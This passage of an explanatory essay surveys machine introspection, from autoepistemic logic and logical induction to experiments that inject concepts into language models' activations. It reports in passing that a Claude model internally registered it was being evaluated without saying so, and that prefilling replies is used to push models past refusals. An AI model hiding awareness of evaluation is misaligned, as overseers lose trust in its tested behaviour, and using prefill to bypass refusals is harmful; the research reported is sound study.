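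Self-reference causes further trouble. If the reasoner's only premise is $LP \rightarrow P$ ("if I believe $P$, then $P$ is true"), it may consistently believe $P$ or not, but a belief in $P$ would be supported only by itself. If its only premise is $\neg LP \rightarrow P$ ("if I don't believe $P$, then $P$ is true"), no set of beliefs is acceptable. A reasoner that doesn't believe $P$ can immediately derive it, but once it believes $P$, it no longer has grounds for doing so, and it can't take an intermediate position because its beliefs are all or nothing.

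An autoepistemic reasoner can report its beliefs and reason about how complete they are, but it cannot revise its own rules of inference.

### Schubert's requirements for self-awareness

The argument about the brother depends on the premise "I would know". Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, considers a household robot that has to say whether anyone phoned while its owner was out. A robot that answers "no" whenever it has no record of a call will be wrong if someone rang while it was out of earshot. Schubert proposes that the robot instead reason from explicit beliefs about itself: it hears the phone when it is conscious and nearby, it remembers such events for at least several days, its records show that it was conscious and nearby, and it remembers no call. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the owner can look for the faulty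 premise.

Schubert also avoids assuming logical omniscience. The robot finds out whether it knows something by querying its own memory with a procedure that can do limited inference. Most people can work out almost at once that Copenhagen is north of Rome, so they may count as already believing it. But they have to calculate whether 4,567 is prime, so they don't yet believe the answer.

Explicit self-awareness, as Schubert defines it, presupposes a detailed self-model that covers the agent's body, history, abilities, goals and knowledge, along with general abilities to reason and plan. It then has three requirements:

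1. The agent's self-knowledge is in a form that is easy to examine and interpret.
2. The agent can display this knowledge itself, preferably in ordinary language.
3. The agent can reason about itself with the same methods that it uses for everything else.

Neither self-monitoring nor explaining one's actions is enough. Thermostats and operating systems monitor themselves. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early program for conversing about toy blocks, could explain its actions without, in Schubert's view, understanding its explanations.

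Even a simple claim to know something needs careful treatment. Suppose a robot's only information about Bill's phone number is that it is "the easiest phone number". A careless logic would let the robot conclude that there is a number it knows to be Bill's, even though it could not dial that number. Schubert therefore requires the robot's knowledge to contain the actual digits.

These requirements concern how an agent stores and uses knowledge about itself. Schubert expected this knowledge to help agents recover from errors and learn, but an agent could meet all three requirements without changing how it reasons.

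### A program that repairs its own reasoning

Meta-AQUA, which Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, describe, does use information about its own reasoning to change itself. It reads short stories and tries to explain what the characters do. In one story, Elvis is bored and asks Lynn to play ball, and Lynn hits the ball hard so that it will reach him. Suppose the program's only explanation for hitting is that people hit things to hurt them. It predicts that Lynn wants to hurt the ball, and the story contradicts this. The program then learns from the failure in three steps:

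1. *Assigning blame.* It examines a stored trace of its reasoning, which records the prediction and the reasons for it, and finds that it had no alternative explanation for hitting.
2. *Deciding what to learn.* It sets itself goals, such as acquiring the explanation that people hit balls to move them, and learning when each explanation applies.
3. *Planning how to learn.* It chooses learning algorithms from a library and puts them in order.

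The order in which the algorithms run matters because one can undo the work of another. For example, one algorithm might delete memories whose confidence is at or below a threshold, while another raises the confidence of useful memories. If deletion runs first, it may remove a useful memory before its confidence can be raised. In Cox and Ram's experiments, the program learned significantly better when it set explicit goals and planned than when it reacted to each failure. Running the algorithms in an arbitrary order could be worse than not learning at all.

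Meta-AQUA thus has all four abilities to some degree. It records its own reasoning, represents that reasoning as a cause of its mistakes, diagnoses faults, and chooses how to change its knowledge. But its designers supplied the list of possible faults, the procedure for assigning blame and the library of algorithms, and the program does not revise them. It also looks for faults only when a result differs from what it expected, so it misses errors that never lead to an unexpected result. Cox, Oates and Perlis later acknowledged in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* that such systems had numerous problems and lacked detail, citing Meta-AQUA as one of two examples.

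### Beliefs as market prices

None of these systems has general guarantees on the accuracy of its beliefs about its own uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides such guarantees for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities.

Each day, a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, supplies the reasoner with more theorems. On day $n$, the reasoner assigns every statement $\phi$ a probability $P_n(\phi)$, usually long before anyone could prove or refute $\phi$. Garrabrant and colleagues treat this probability as a market price. A share in $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false. At a probability of 0.7, anyone can buy a share from the reasoner, or sell one to it, for 70 cents.

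Traders are strategies for making money from bad prices. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has risked at most \$10 by then, and it gains 50 cents on every share it buys after that. A trader can also profit from a statement's price whatever the statement means. If $\phi$ costs 30 cents and "not $\phi$" costs 50, buying both costs 80 cents and is sure to return \$1.

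A trader exploits the reasoner if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. More precisely, let $T_i$ be its trades on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ be any assignment of true and false to all statements that is compatible, by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with what the proof process has established by day $n$. The trader exploits the reasoner if the possible values of its holdings,

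$$\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big),$$

taken over all days $n$ and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to work out its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), this particular limit is not crucial, but some limit is needed. The traditional argument for the laws of probability requires that no bookmaker at all can guarantee a profit at the reasoner's expense, and a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee one.

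Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, gives them budgets, and combines them into one, giving less weight to those later in the list. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, however the statements turn out. These gains total at most \$1, so the combined trader cannot exploit the prices. If any single trader could exploit them, the combined trader could too, so none can.

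Many other properties follow from this criterion. The probability the reasoner assigns to each statement converges, and the limiting probabilities obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns patterns before it can check them. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner comes to expect one of these outputs from each new run long before the run could finish. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of $\pi$, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent.

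A logical inductor can also raise a probability from zero, which a Bayesian reasoner cannot do, so this step in the argument against Bayesian reasoners does not apply to it. On any given day, the algorithm assigns probability zero to all but finitely many statements, and it later assigns many of them a positive probability.

### What a logical inductor believes about its beliefs

The algorithm is itself a mathematical object, so "on day $n$, the price of $\phi$ is above 0.7" is a mathematical statement with a price of its own. The introspection theorem concerns whether such prices are accurate. Take any efficiently computable sequence of statements $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, and a lower limit $a_n$ and an upper limit $b_n$ for each day, which may depend on the market's prices in an efficiently expressible, continuous way. Then for any efficiently computable sequence of positive margins $\delta_n$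 that shrinks to zero, there is a sequence of positive errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day $n$:

- if $P_n(\phi_n)$ lies between $a_n + \delta_n$ and $b_n - \delta_n$, then $P_n(\text{“}a_n < P_n(\phi_n) < b_n\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$
- if $P_n(\phi_n)$ lies outside the range from $a_n - \delta_n$ to $b_n + \delta_n$, then $P_n(\text{“}a_n < P_n(\phi_n) < b_n\text{”}) < \varepsilon_n$

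Suppose the limits are 0.6 and 0.8 and the margin has shrunk to 0.01. If the reasoner gives $\phi_n$ a probability of 0.7, it is nearly certain that this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. If it gives 0.9, it is nearly certain that the probability is outside that range. At 0.805, which is within the margin, the theorem guarantees nothing. Nor does it guarantee anything about a particular statement on an early day, because the reasoner has to learn how statements about its probabilities relate to the probabilities themselves.

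Traders make this work because their strategies can respond to the current day's prices. If $\phi_n$ costs 70 cents but "the price is between 60 and 80 cents" is cheap, a trader can buy a share in the second statement and wait for the proof. The reasoner's belief about its probability therefore depends on that probability. An outsider who could not see the prices would have to run the whole algorithm to learn the same thing, so the reasoner arguably has privileged access too. The second statement is explicitly about the first one's price, so it also looks like a second-order representation.

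Statements that contradict their own prices are the hardest test. Let $\chi_n$ be the statement "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ will be below 80 cents".

| Price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ | The statement is | A share is worth | Profitable trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | True | \$1 | Buy |
| 79 cents | True | \$1 | Buy |
| 80 cents | False | Nothing | Sell |
| 95 cents | False | Nothing | Sell |

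If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's strategy to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between. They prove that for any rational threshold $p$ between 0 and 1, the price of such a statement converges to $p$:

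$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\chi_n^p) = p$$

The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. This resembles the solution used by reflective oracles, which answer at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold. The reasoner still cannot predict its own contrarian. An observer with enough computing power could calculate the exact price and always be right about $\chi_n$, just as an observer with a copy of a Bayesian reasoner could predict an environment that always did the opposite of what the reasoner predicted.

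The introspection theorem shows that logical inductors, which need not be AGIs, form accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, in a way that depends on those beliefs. This refutes the claim that no machine that reasons under uncertainty can introspect.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor also has justified expectations about what it will believe after more thought. Let $f(n)$ be some later day that is not too hard to calculate. For any efficiently computable sequence of statements,

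$$P_n(\phi_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the reasoner's expectation on day $n$, and $\approx$ means that the difference shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The reasoner's current probability comes to match the probability it expects to have later, as van Fraassen's reflection principle requires of a Bayesian. Unlike a Bayesian, however, a logical inductor can change its probabilities through calculation alone.

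The self-trust theorem is stronger. For any thresholds $p_n$ that depend on the market's prices in the same efficient and continuous way as the earlier limits,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\phi_n) \cdot I_n\big] \gtrsim p_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big], \qquad I_n = \text{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n\big)$$

$\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise, and $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero. $I_n$ is 0 if the later probability is at or below $p_n$, and rises steadily to 1 as that probability goes from $p_n$ to $p_n + \delta_n$. Roughly, a logical inductor gives a statement a probability of at least 95 per cent conditional on later giving it more than 95 per cent, even if its current unconditional probability for the statement is low.

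The switch must be gradual because complete trust would be a mistake. One example is the statement "on day $f(n)$, my probability for this statement will be below 0.5". If the later probability is assumed to be exactly 0.5, the statement is certainly false, so the reasoner should not defer to its later self. If the later probability is only assumed to be extremely close to 0.5, the reasoner should answer about 0.5, and it does.

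The theorem applies to the later outputs of the algorithm as mathematically defined. It does not cover a machine whose hardware has been damaged by radiation, because that machine's later beliefs might differ from those outputs.

A logical inductor can also assess the axioms its proof process relies on. If the axioms are consistent, it learns to expect that a search for a contradiction in them will fail within any computable length of proof, but it never becomes certain that they are consistent in general. Such limits matter more when a reasoner must prove that a successor is safe, where Löb's theorem is the obstacle.

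### What logical inductors still lack

The guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can calculate how long that is. No program can compute, for every statement and every margin, a day by which the statement's price must be within that margin of \$1 if the statement is provable. If one could, it would be possible to decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time, and no program can decide this for all statements. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and compare its role to that of Solomonoff's predictor, which is useful in theory but not as software. They suggest that a version with a few simple traders and approximate prices might work in a narrow field.

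A logical inductor also can't choose which statements to concentrate on. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't direct it to related ones. Meta-AQUA is much cruder, but it does choose what to learn next. A logical inductor doesn't take actions either, although Garrabrant and colleagues note that the framework could cover observations such as the pixels of a webcam image.

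Finally, a logical inductor does not revise its own algorithm. Traders that lose their budgets lose their influence on prices, and a trader can copy the forecasts of another program if that program is efficient enough, so the inductor can benefit from a better method. But the list of traders, their starting weights and the procedure for setting prices never change. Even if the inductor assigned a probability close to 1 to the claim that another program would produce the same prices in a thousandth of the time, it would keep using its own slower procedure.

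## Whether language models can report their own internal states

A theorem guarantees that a logical inductor's beliefs about its own probabilities become accurate in the long run, but no such theorem covers language models. Language models are trained on text full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description of an internal state without any access to its own internal states. Researchers therefore look for questions about a model that it could not answer from its training text or by rereading the conversation.

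### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model to predict the first one's responses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts that the first model predicted its own responses more accurately than the second model did, and that Binder and colleagues concluded it had privileged access.

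The advantage might instead come from resemblance, since models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested this for models' knowledge of grammar by comparing models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. They found no advantage beyond what resemblance could explain.

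Another possibility is that the model runs through the imagined situation as if it were real and reports the response it arrives at. Singh and colleagues discuss this possibility, and Binder and colleagues also recognised it. An outsider without a copy of the model could not do this, so it would count as privileged access, but the model would not need to represent any of its own states. People do something similar in Byrne's account of self-knowledge.

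Song and colleagues tested models' reports of their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. The models could appear to introspect under the lightweight definition, but not under the stricter one, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than an outsider's estimate. A model can estimate its temperature from the text it has written, since a chaotic sentence suggests a high setting, but another reader can make the same estimate from the same text.

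In an experiment much like the one in which people chose between rental homes, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models then reported those weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of what people want in a home. Singh and colleagues regard the controls as strong but note, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later recalled. The report would then be accurate self-knowledge, but the model would not be observing a decision as it made it.

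Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. But such self-knowledge is patchy. Rudolf Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would follow in a given situation, and the models' predictions were only slightly better than chance.

### Labels taken from a model's own activity

Other researchers have tested models directly on their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Li Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activations along a chosen direction while it read short descriptions of actions, and sorted the descriptions into two groups by these measurements. They then showed the model examples labeled by group and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that the model could monitor its own activations.

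Singh and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier with no access to the model's internal processing could predict the labels as well as the model did. They trained it on the numbers that represent the words of each description before the network processes them. The classifier matched or beat the model, so the labels were predictable from the text alone. In another test, they chose a direction unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, and the model's accuracy fell to about what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

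A second experiment, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, set a model's factual knowledge against a false statement in the prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome". The researchers measured how strongly the network's activity supported each answer, divided the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3-70B correctly predicted the level for the true answer 46 per cent of the time. A classifier given only representations of "France" and "Rome", with no sign that anyone had made a false statement, was right 50 per cent of the time. For Gemma 3-27B, the figures were 48 and 57 per cent.

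Both experiments derived their labels from internal states, but a model could predict those labels from the text without access to the states. A better test would need an internal state that the text does not reveal.

### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, created such states by adding them to the network, a method that Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens to "targeted digital neurosurgery". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the main experiment has five steps:

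1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. What remains is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activity and will do so on some trials, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
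4. On injection trials, add a multiple of the bread vector to the activations while the model processes the question and writes its answer.
5. On control trials, leave the activations alone. Have another model grade all the answers.

If $h$ is the model's normal activity at the chosen layer, $v$ is the vector for the concept and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection, the fourth step replaces $h$ with

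$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The question is worded the same whether or not there is an injection, so someone who saw only the question would have to guess the answer. But the researcher knows exactly what an accurate report should contain.

Two of the four criteria Lindsey proposed for introspective awareness are accuracy and grounding. A model's description of its state is accurate if it is true, and grounded if a change in the state would change the description. A model that calls itself a neural network because it learned to in training is accurate, but its statement is not grounded in an inspection of its own structure.

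The third criterion, internality, excludes cases in which a model learns about its state by reading its own output. A model that keeps writing about bread might infer after a few sentences that something has drawn it to the subject. Lindsey therefore counts a trial as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept.

The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation, Lindsey's counterpart to second-order representation. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it is likely to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" simply because "love" is now the most likely next word after "about". That answer would be true, even though nothing in the model had registered the state before it produced the word. Asking whether the model detects an injected thought makes this harder, because making "love" more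 likely does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is only indirect and that the experiments do not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

### What the Claude models detected

Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable, each detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released versions of the models reported an injection in 100 control trials.

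In one example, Lindsey made a vector by comparing activations for text in capital letters with activations for ordinary text. When he added this vector to Opus 4.1's activations, the model immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as overly intense, and on other trials it claimed to have emotional reactions. The experiment gives no way to check either claim.

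Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that injections make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Opus 4.1 also still detected 18 per cent of injections when Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it did not have to claim a detection in order to write about the concept.

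Opus 4.1's ability to detect injected concepts depended on how Lindsey asked. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of injections, the model said "yes" 42 per cent of the time under injection and 20 per cent of the time without it. But only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspective awareness. Random vectors, which represent no particular concept, were also harder to detect. The model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength.

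Lindsey also tested whether injections merely made the model misread its input. He gave the models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept at the words of that sentence. The models could often name the concept when asked what word they were thinking about, and they could still copy the sentence correctly when asked to repeat it. All the models did much better than chance at the two tasks together.

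### Disowning an answer

People who use a language model through its programming interface can write the start of its reply, which is called prefilling. In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied that the word was an accident.

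The model could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether it had, Lindsey repeated the conversation but injected the vector for bread before the prefilled word. The text was unchanged, yet the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector only after the prefilled word did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activity before the word appeared.

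This is some of the best evidence that a model can consult its earlier states, because the model did so without being told to introspect. People sometimes prefill replies to get models to do things they would otherwise refuse, and comparing a reply with earlier activity could help a model detect this. The mechanism might be simple, though. Models continually predict the next word, and Lindsey suggests that a circuit could compare the predicted word with the one that appeared.

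The invented reasons resemble those people gave in the choice-blindness experiments, except that Lindsey misled the model by changing its internal activity rather than its input.

The prefill effect was strongest in a layer just past the middle of the network, and injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect. Lindsey infers that the models have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of self-report, and finds no evidence of a general ability to inspect their own activity.

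### Detecting a thought without identifying it

Outside researchers cannot alter the activations of Claude models, so they have mostly repeated the experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

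Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named the concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Llama's maximums were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. These figures exclude answers that the injection had made incoherent. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3 per cent. The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts, although one would expect them to be related if the models could sense what those concepts were.

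Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have an internal signal that something is unusual, which says little or nothing about what it is. They then arrive at the correct concept, when they do, because the injection keeps pushing them to write about it. Three further experiments support this account:

- Stopping the injection before the model began its answer barely changed Qwen's detection rate, but at later layers it greatly reduced how often the model mentioned the concept.
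- Putting the concept's name in the model's previous reply helped it to name the concept much more than it helped it to detect the injection. At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent.
- Wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

The late arrival of correct answers affects how Lindsey's 20 per cent should be interpreted. The third criterion requires only that a model report the injection before it names the concept. A model could meet it by detecting an anomaly first and naming the concept only after the injected vector has influenced its choice of words. Lindsey makes much the same point and considers the initial detection more interesting, because a model injected with a vector for bread can be expected to mention bread.

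Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections can produce false claims. They asked Qwen whether someone had injected thoughts into a different model, and at many layers it answered "yes" as often as when the question was about itself. At a layer and strength where it distinguished the two questions, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time. In 16.3 per cent of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such settings, it reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, so a tendency to say "yes" does not explain all of those reports. But it may explain some, and Lindsey's controls would not have detected this because the unrelated questions did not mention injections.

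The results for Llama are less certain. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* found no effect in the same model under a strict criterion that required it to both detect the injection and identify the concept.

### How much depends on the question

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a vector representing a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each word so that it does not have to recalculate them. Because the injection had stopped and the text was the same in every trial, the vector could influence the answer only through these stored results.

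Without further help, the model's average probability of answering "yes" was 0.2 per cent on control trials and 0.3 per cent on injection trials. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one.

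To compare prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers. With the document, this gives

$$\frac{39.9 + 99.2}{2} \approx 69.6 \text{ per cent}$$

A model that ignored the injection would score 50 per cent. The same document had very different effects on three models:

| Model | Score without document | Score with document |
|---|---|---|
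| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

A score below 50 per cent means that Llama became less likely to answer "yes" when there was an injection. A researcher who tested each model with only one prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which models can introspect, depending on the prompt.

The smaller Qwen model did best, at 84 per cent, when the added document was meaningless filler and the question was only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Mentioning injected thoughts may trigger a trained habit of denying inner states, and the vaguer question may avoid this. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the vaguer question is easier. An active representation of bread could lead the model to answer "yes" to "Is some concept salient?" even if the model doesn't represent the fact that the concept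 is active.

The researchers also gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. With the best prompt, its internal probabilities identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". They conveyed 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's account, in which the models do not know what the concept is. The two reply that an injection can leave traces that affect later answers without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Detection was no better than chance with the prompt that gave the best identification, so here too the model could identify concepts without reliably detecting the injection.

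In both studies, the models carried more information about injections than their answers revealed. Researchers can estimate which word a network would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In the smaller Qwen model, the probability of "yes" on injection trials approached 100 per cent near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models answered "no", the odds of "yes" over "no" had often been 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials before the final layers suppressed "yes". A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing.

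### The circuit behind a "yes"

If the final layers can suppress a "yes", training may determine whether a model reports what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) compared versions of Google's Gemma3-27B from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the model reported an injection on 42.3 per cent of control trials and about 40 per cent of injection trials, so its answers carried no information about whether an injection had occurred. Afterwards, it reported no injections on control trials and detected a moderate share of the real ones.

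In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public versions from every stage of training, the ability appeared at the stage that trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it. The subject of the answers hardly mattered, since training on any one subject produced the ability to some extent.

Macar and colleagues then traced how Gemma produces its answer. In the layers just after the injection, many components respond to different kinds of unusual activity. They suppress a shared set of later components, called gates, that otherwise promote the answer "no", and this suppression is the main way an injection produces a "yes". Untrained versions of the model lack this circuit, which would explain their false reports of injections. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) adopts Lindsey's criteria and also finds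 that the process has two stages.

The circuit is more complex than a rule that reports tampering whenever activity exceeds a threshold. The researchers made vectors from pairs of easily detected concepts. For 23.3 per cent of these pairs, adding the vector and subtracting it both produced a "yes", which could not happen if a single direction in the network's activity controlled the answer. Identifying the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

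It is harder to tell whether the gates represent the model's own state. Many different disturbances affect the same gates, which is one of the signs Singh and colleagues listed. But a burglar alarm with sensors on every window also combines many signals into one without representing anything about itself. Evidence that other processes use the signal, another sign on their list, would be stronger.

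The researchers also found that training limits this ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, although false claims rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false claims. So the low detection rates in most experiments partly reflect what models have learned to say about themselves.

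### Unusual states and unusual prompts

An injection makes a model's activity unusual, so the experiments so far cannot distinguish a model that detects tampering from one that detects anything unusual. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they did not alter the activations directly but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

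Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result. They rarely reported an injected thought on ordinary control trials and correctly reported a fair number on injection trials. But they also frequently reported an injected thought when the researchers had only changed the prompt. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen strongly favoured "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed this test.

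These models evidently cannot tell where an unusual state came from, but they may still detect the state itself. A prompt about an obsession presumably changes a model's activity, so a model that answers "yes" might be correctly reporting an abnormal state but misidentifying its cause. Insomniacs who wrongly blame stress make a similar mistake. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its states without knowing their origin, and that a system could learn to recognise injections without any second-order representation. They conclude that success in Lindsey's test is not enough to establish introspection in the strong sense, which leaves open whether the models have it.

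The test could not be run on Claude. Lindsey's sentence-copying experiment suggests that Claude models can distinguish injected concepts from text to some degree, but it did not include misleading prompts, so it does not answer the objection.

### Training models to detect injections

Training can raise low detection rates. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-7B, a small model, detected only 1.2 per cent of injections before training. Afterwards, it could reliably detect and identify vectors that the researchers had added at a single word, so it had to retain the information until it answered. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect every injection and identify 84 per cent of them.

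The main result of the second paper is that training a model only to detect injections did little to help it identify them. Neither kind of training did much to improve the model's control over which concepts were active inside it. One would expect a general capacity for self-observation to improve performance on related tasks. The models seem instead to have learned a specialised skill, much as a person might learn to recognise the onset of a migraine without gaining insight into their other mental states.

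A high score after training is therefore less informative than a modest score without training. Lindsey's result attracted attention because nobody had trained the Claude models to detect injections, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

### How much the rival explanations cover

Critics have several explanations for positive results in open models. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether an injection raises the probability of "yes" only for a question about injected thoughts, or also shifts answers to unrelated factual questions in the same way. It concludes that current open models fail both the internality and the metacognitive criteria. Lederman and Mahowald would disagree, at least about the layers where models reported injected thoughts more often than they agreed with any false claim tested.

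*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models. It examined how models' trained denials of having mental states affect their answers, and how far the successes could be explained without introspection. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent metacognitive access and generally weaken the case for it. Shiller does not consider the question settled, because only developers can directly test the most promising models. But since open models can produce similar results for less interesting reasons, Shiller thinks the developers now have to show that their models are different.

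This seems the right standard for claims about a general ability to introspect. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that some models' answers depend on internal states that the text does not reveal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained this effect from stored results alone, and Macar and colleagues were able to strengthen it by altering the network.

Even accurate self-reports can leave out much of a model's internal state, some of which outsiders can detect with the right tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6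 before its release, it found cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings.

### Which of the four abilities models have

The best evidence that language models can report their own states comes from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They sometimes detected and named injected concepts, and their judgements about prefilled words depended on their earlier activity. Several open models, including Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B, can detect some injections, but they are much worse at identifying the injected concept and easily confuse injections with unusual prompts. These abilities meet the lightweight definition of introspection and, on injection trials, the criterion of privileged access, but no experiment has established second-order representation. The successful reports concern an artificial disturbance, and Lindsey warns that it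 is unclear how they relate to a model's normal operation.

Models can also partly *model themselves*. GPT-4o's reports of its trained-in weights are the clearest case, but Lindsey would not call them introspection because they describe a stable tendency rather than a passing state.

Most of the evidence on *judging one's own method* concerns individual answers. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well on suitably presented multiple-choice questions, and that models could be trained to predict whether they knew an answer. As with people's confidence, this does not require second-order representation. An earlier study by Lindsey and others found that one model used separate circuits to recognise a familiar name and to retrieve facts about it, so such a model can judge that it knows something without examining that knowledge.

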